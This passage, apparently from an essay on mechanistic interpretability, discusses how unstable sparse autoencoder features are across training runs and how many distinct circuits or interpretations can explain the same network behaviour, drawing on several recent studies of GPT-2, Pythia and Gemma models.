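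In GPT-2, the shared region is much bigger than a plane. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and even a random subspace of that size would contain 60% of a random vector's squared length on average. So the simulation shows a possible cause of instability, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

Stability is also a limited standard, because a procedure that always returned the model's native axes would be perfectly stable even if those axes had little to do with concepts. But measuring stability does detect something that descriptions miss, since the share of stable features fell sharply on the GPT-2 with random weights.

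### From a group of transformations to a set of fits

We could extend the invariance test by requiring a claim to have the same truth value in every acceptable dictionary. The acceptable dictionaries could be, for instance, all those of a given size and sparsity whose loss is within 5% of the best known. We would then replace "Feature 4012 is active on texts about the bridge" with "every acceptable dictionary contains a feature that is active mainly on texts about the bridge".

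Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, state conditions under which the two tests would nearly agree. They prove that SAEs trained on a random part of the data and on all of it approach the same features, up to reordering, as the data grow. The proof assumes that training succeeds and that all the best fits already share one set of features. If the second assumption holds, the best dictionaries differ only by a symmetry, but a low error doesn't establish that it holds. In their experiments on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million but matched only 2% of its features under a strict criterion, compared with 29% for SAEs trained on 50 million tokens.

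Without that assumption, the extended test loses several things that made the original useful.

A transformation specifies what each claim becomes, so we can follow feature 4012 to its new index. Two dictionaries have no such map between them, so we have to look for a counterpart using a threshold that we choose. Applying two admissible transformations in a row also gives a third, whereas feature A can match B, and B can match C, without A matching C. If A and B have a cosine of 0.7, and so do B and C, the cosine of A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02, which is nearly perpendicular.

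We also can't prove that a claim holds for every dictionary, as we can with algebra for every rescaling, because we can only sample dictionaries by training them. If a claim holds in all of 96 independent runs, it could still fail in up to about 3% of runs at the usual 95% confidence level, and we learn nothing from these runs about other dictionary sizes or penalties. Reporting the share of runs in which the claim holds is more informative than giving a single verdict.

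Finally, a claim about features that fails the test is underdetermined by the criteria we used to accept dictionaries, which is a weaker verdict than meaningless. Using pounds instead of kilograms is not a mistake, but a dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained and can miss things, as the smallest SAE missed "make sure". When acceptable dictionaries disagree, one of them may be wrong, and a better criterion might let us determine which.

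*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for what stays the same at a higher level, such as the subspaces that unstable features share. This works, but a claim about a subspace with hundreds of dimensions is much less informative than a claim about a Golden Gate Bridge feature. Gerasimov and colleagues found a more practical solution for single features. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

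### Several circuits for one behaviour

The same problem affects circuits, the parts of a network that researchers single out as responsible for a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these had 536 interpretations that treated its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

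The weights stayed fixed throughout, so these many explanations exist even under the strictest choice of what to hold fixed, the one that makes every claim about neuron 17 meaningful. Méloux and colleagues had already removed one trivial symmetry by ignoring interpretations that merely swap the names 0 and 1. The median number of explanations found by starting from subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but no network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

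Some of these explanations are compatible. "This part of the network is enough to compute XOR" can be true of two different parts, and adding a harmless connection to a sufficient part can give another sufficient part. The explanations conflict only when we call one of these parts *the* circuit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, also found multiple circuits in pretrained language models, where non-overlapping sets of neurons could each reverse the model's preference between two answers. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network, and they compare this to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which give identical predictions.

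Other explanations might be equivalent, meaning that they say the same thing in different words. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two ways of computing XOR show that interpretations can fail this test. The first computes "A or B" and "A and B", and answers 1 if only the former is true. The second computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", and answers 1 if either is true. If a network's hidden layer contains only the values of "A or B" and "A and B", the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) put that layer in the same state, so it can't represent "A and not B". This network implements the first interpretation but not the second, so the two aren't equivalent, even if some other network implements both.

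Sun and Toneva also applied their similarity score to pretrained models that choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. The score averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This is consistent with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The score can show whether two models share an interpretation, but not which of several interpretations best fits a single model.

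Circuits with different connections can also perform the same task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, using common words to find some and rare words to find others. The circuits' connections differed, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method also separated two rules in small transformers trained to use different components for each, which shows that it could detect real differences. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search draws from a class of interchangeable circuits. If they are right, we can treat the choice of a circuit within that class much like a choice of measurement units.

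Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found the opposite for GPT-2 and the task with two names. Mahale varied seven settings of the search, such as how to disable a connection and how to score the result, using only values from published implementations. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. This is partly because the circuits varied in size from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 that lies wholly inside one of 1,000 shares only 1% of their combined connections. But the circuits also agreed in function barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in whether they located the behaviour mainly in early, middle or late layers.

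The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the procedure. Researchers can remove a connection by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its value on another text, and a part of the network may be sufficient under one intervention but not the other. The claim "these connections are sufficient for the task" is therefore incomplete without the intervention and the score, just as a weight of "150" is incomplete without a unit. Circuits found with the same intervention and score may be interchangeable, but we have to test that by running each on the other's inputs.
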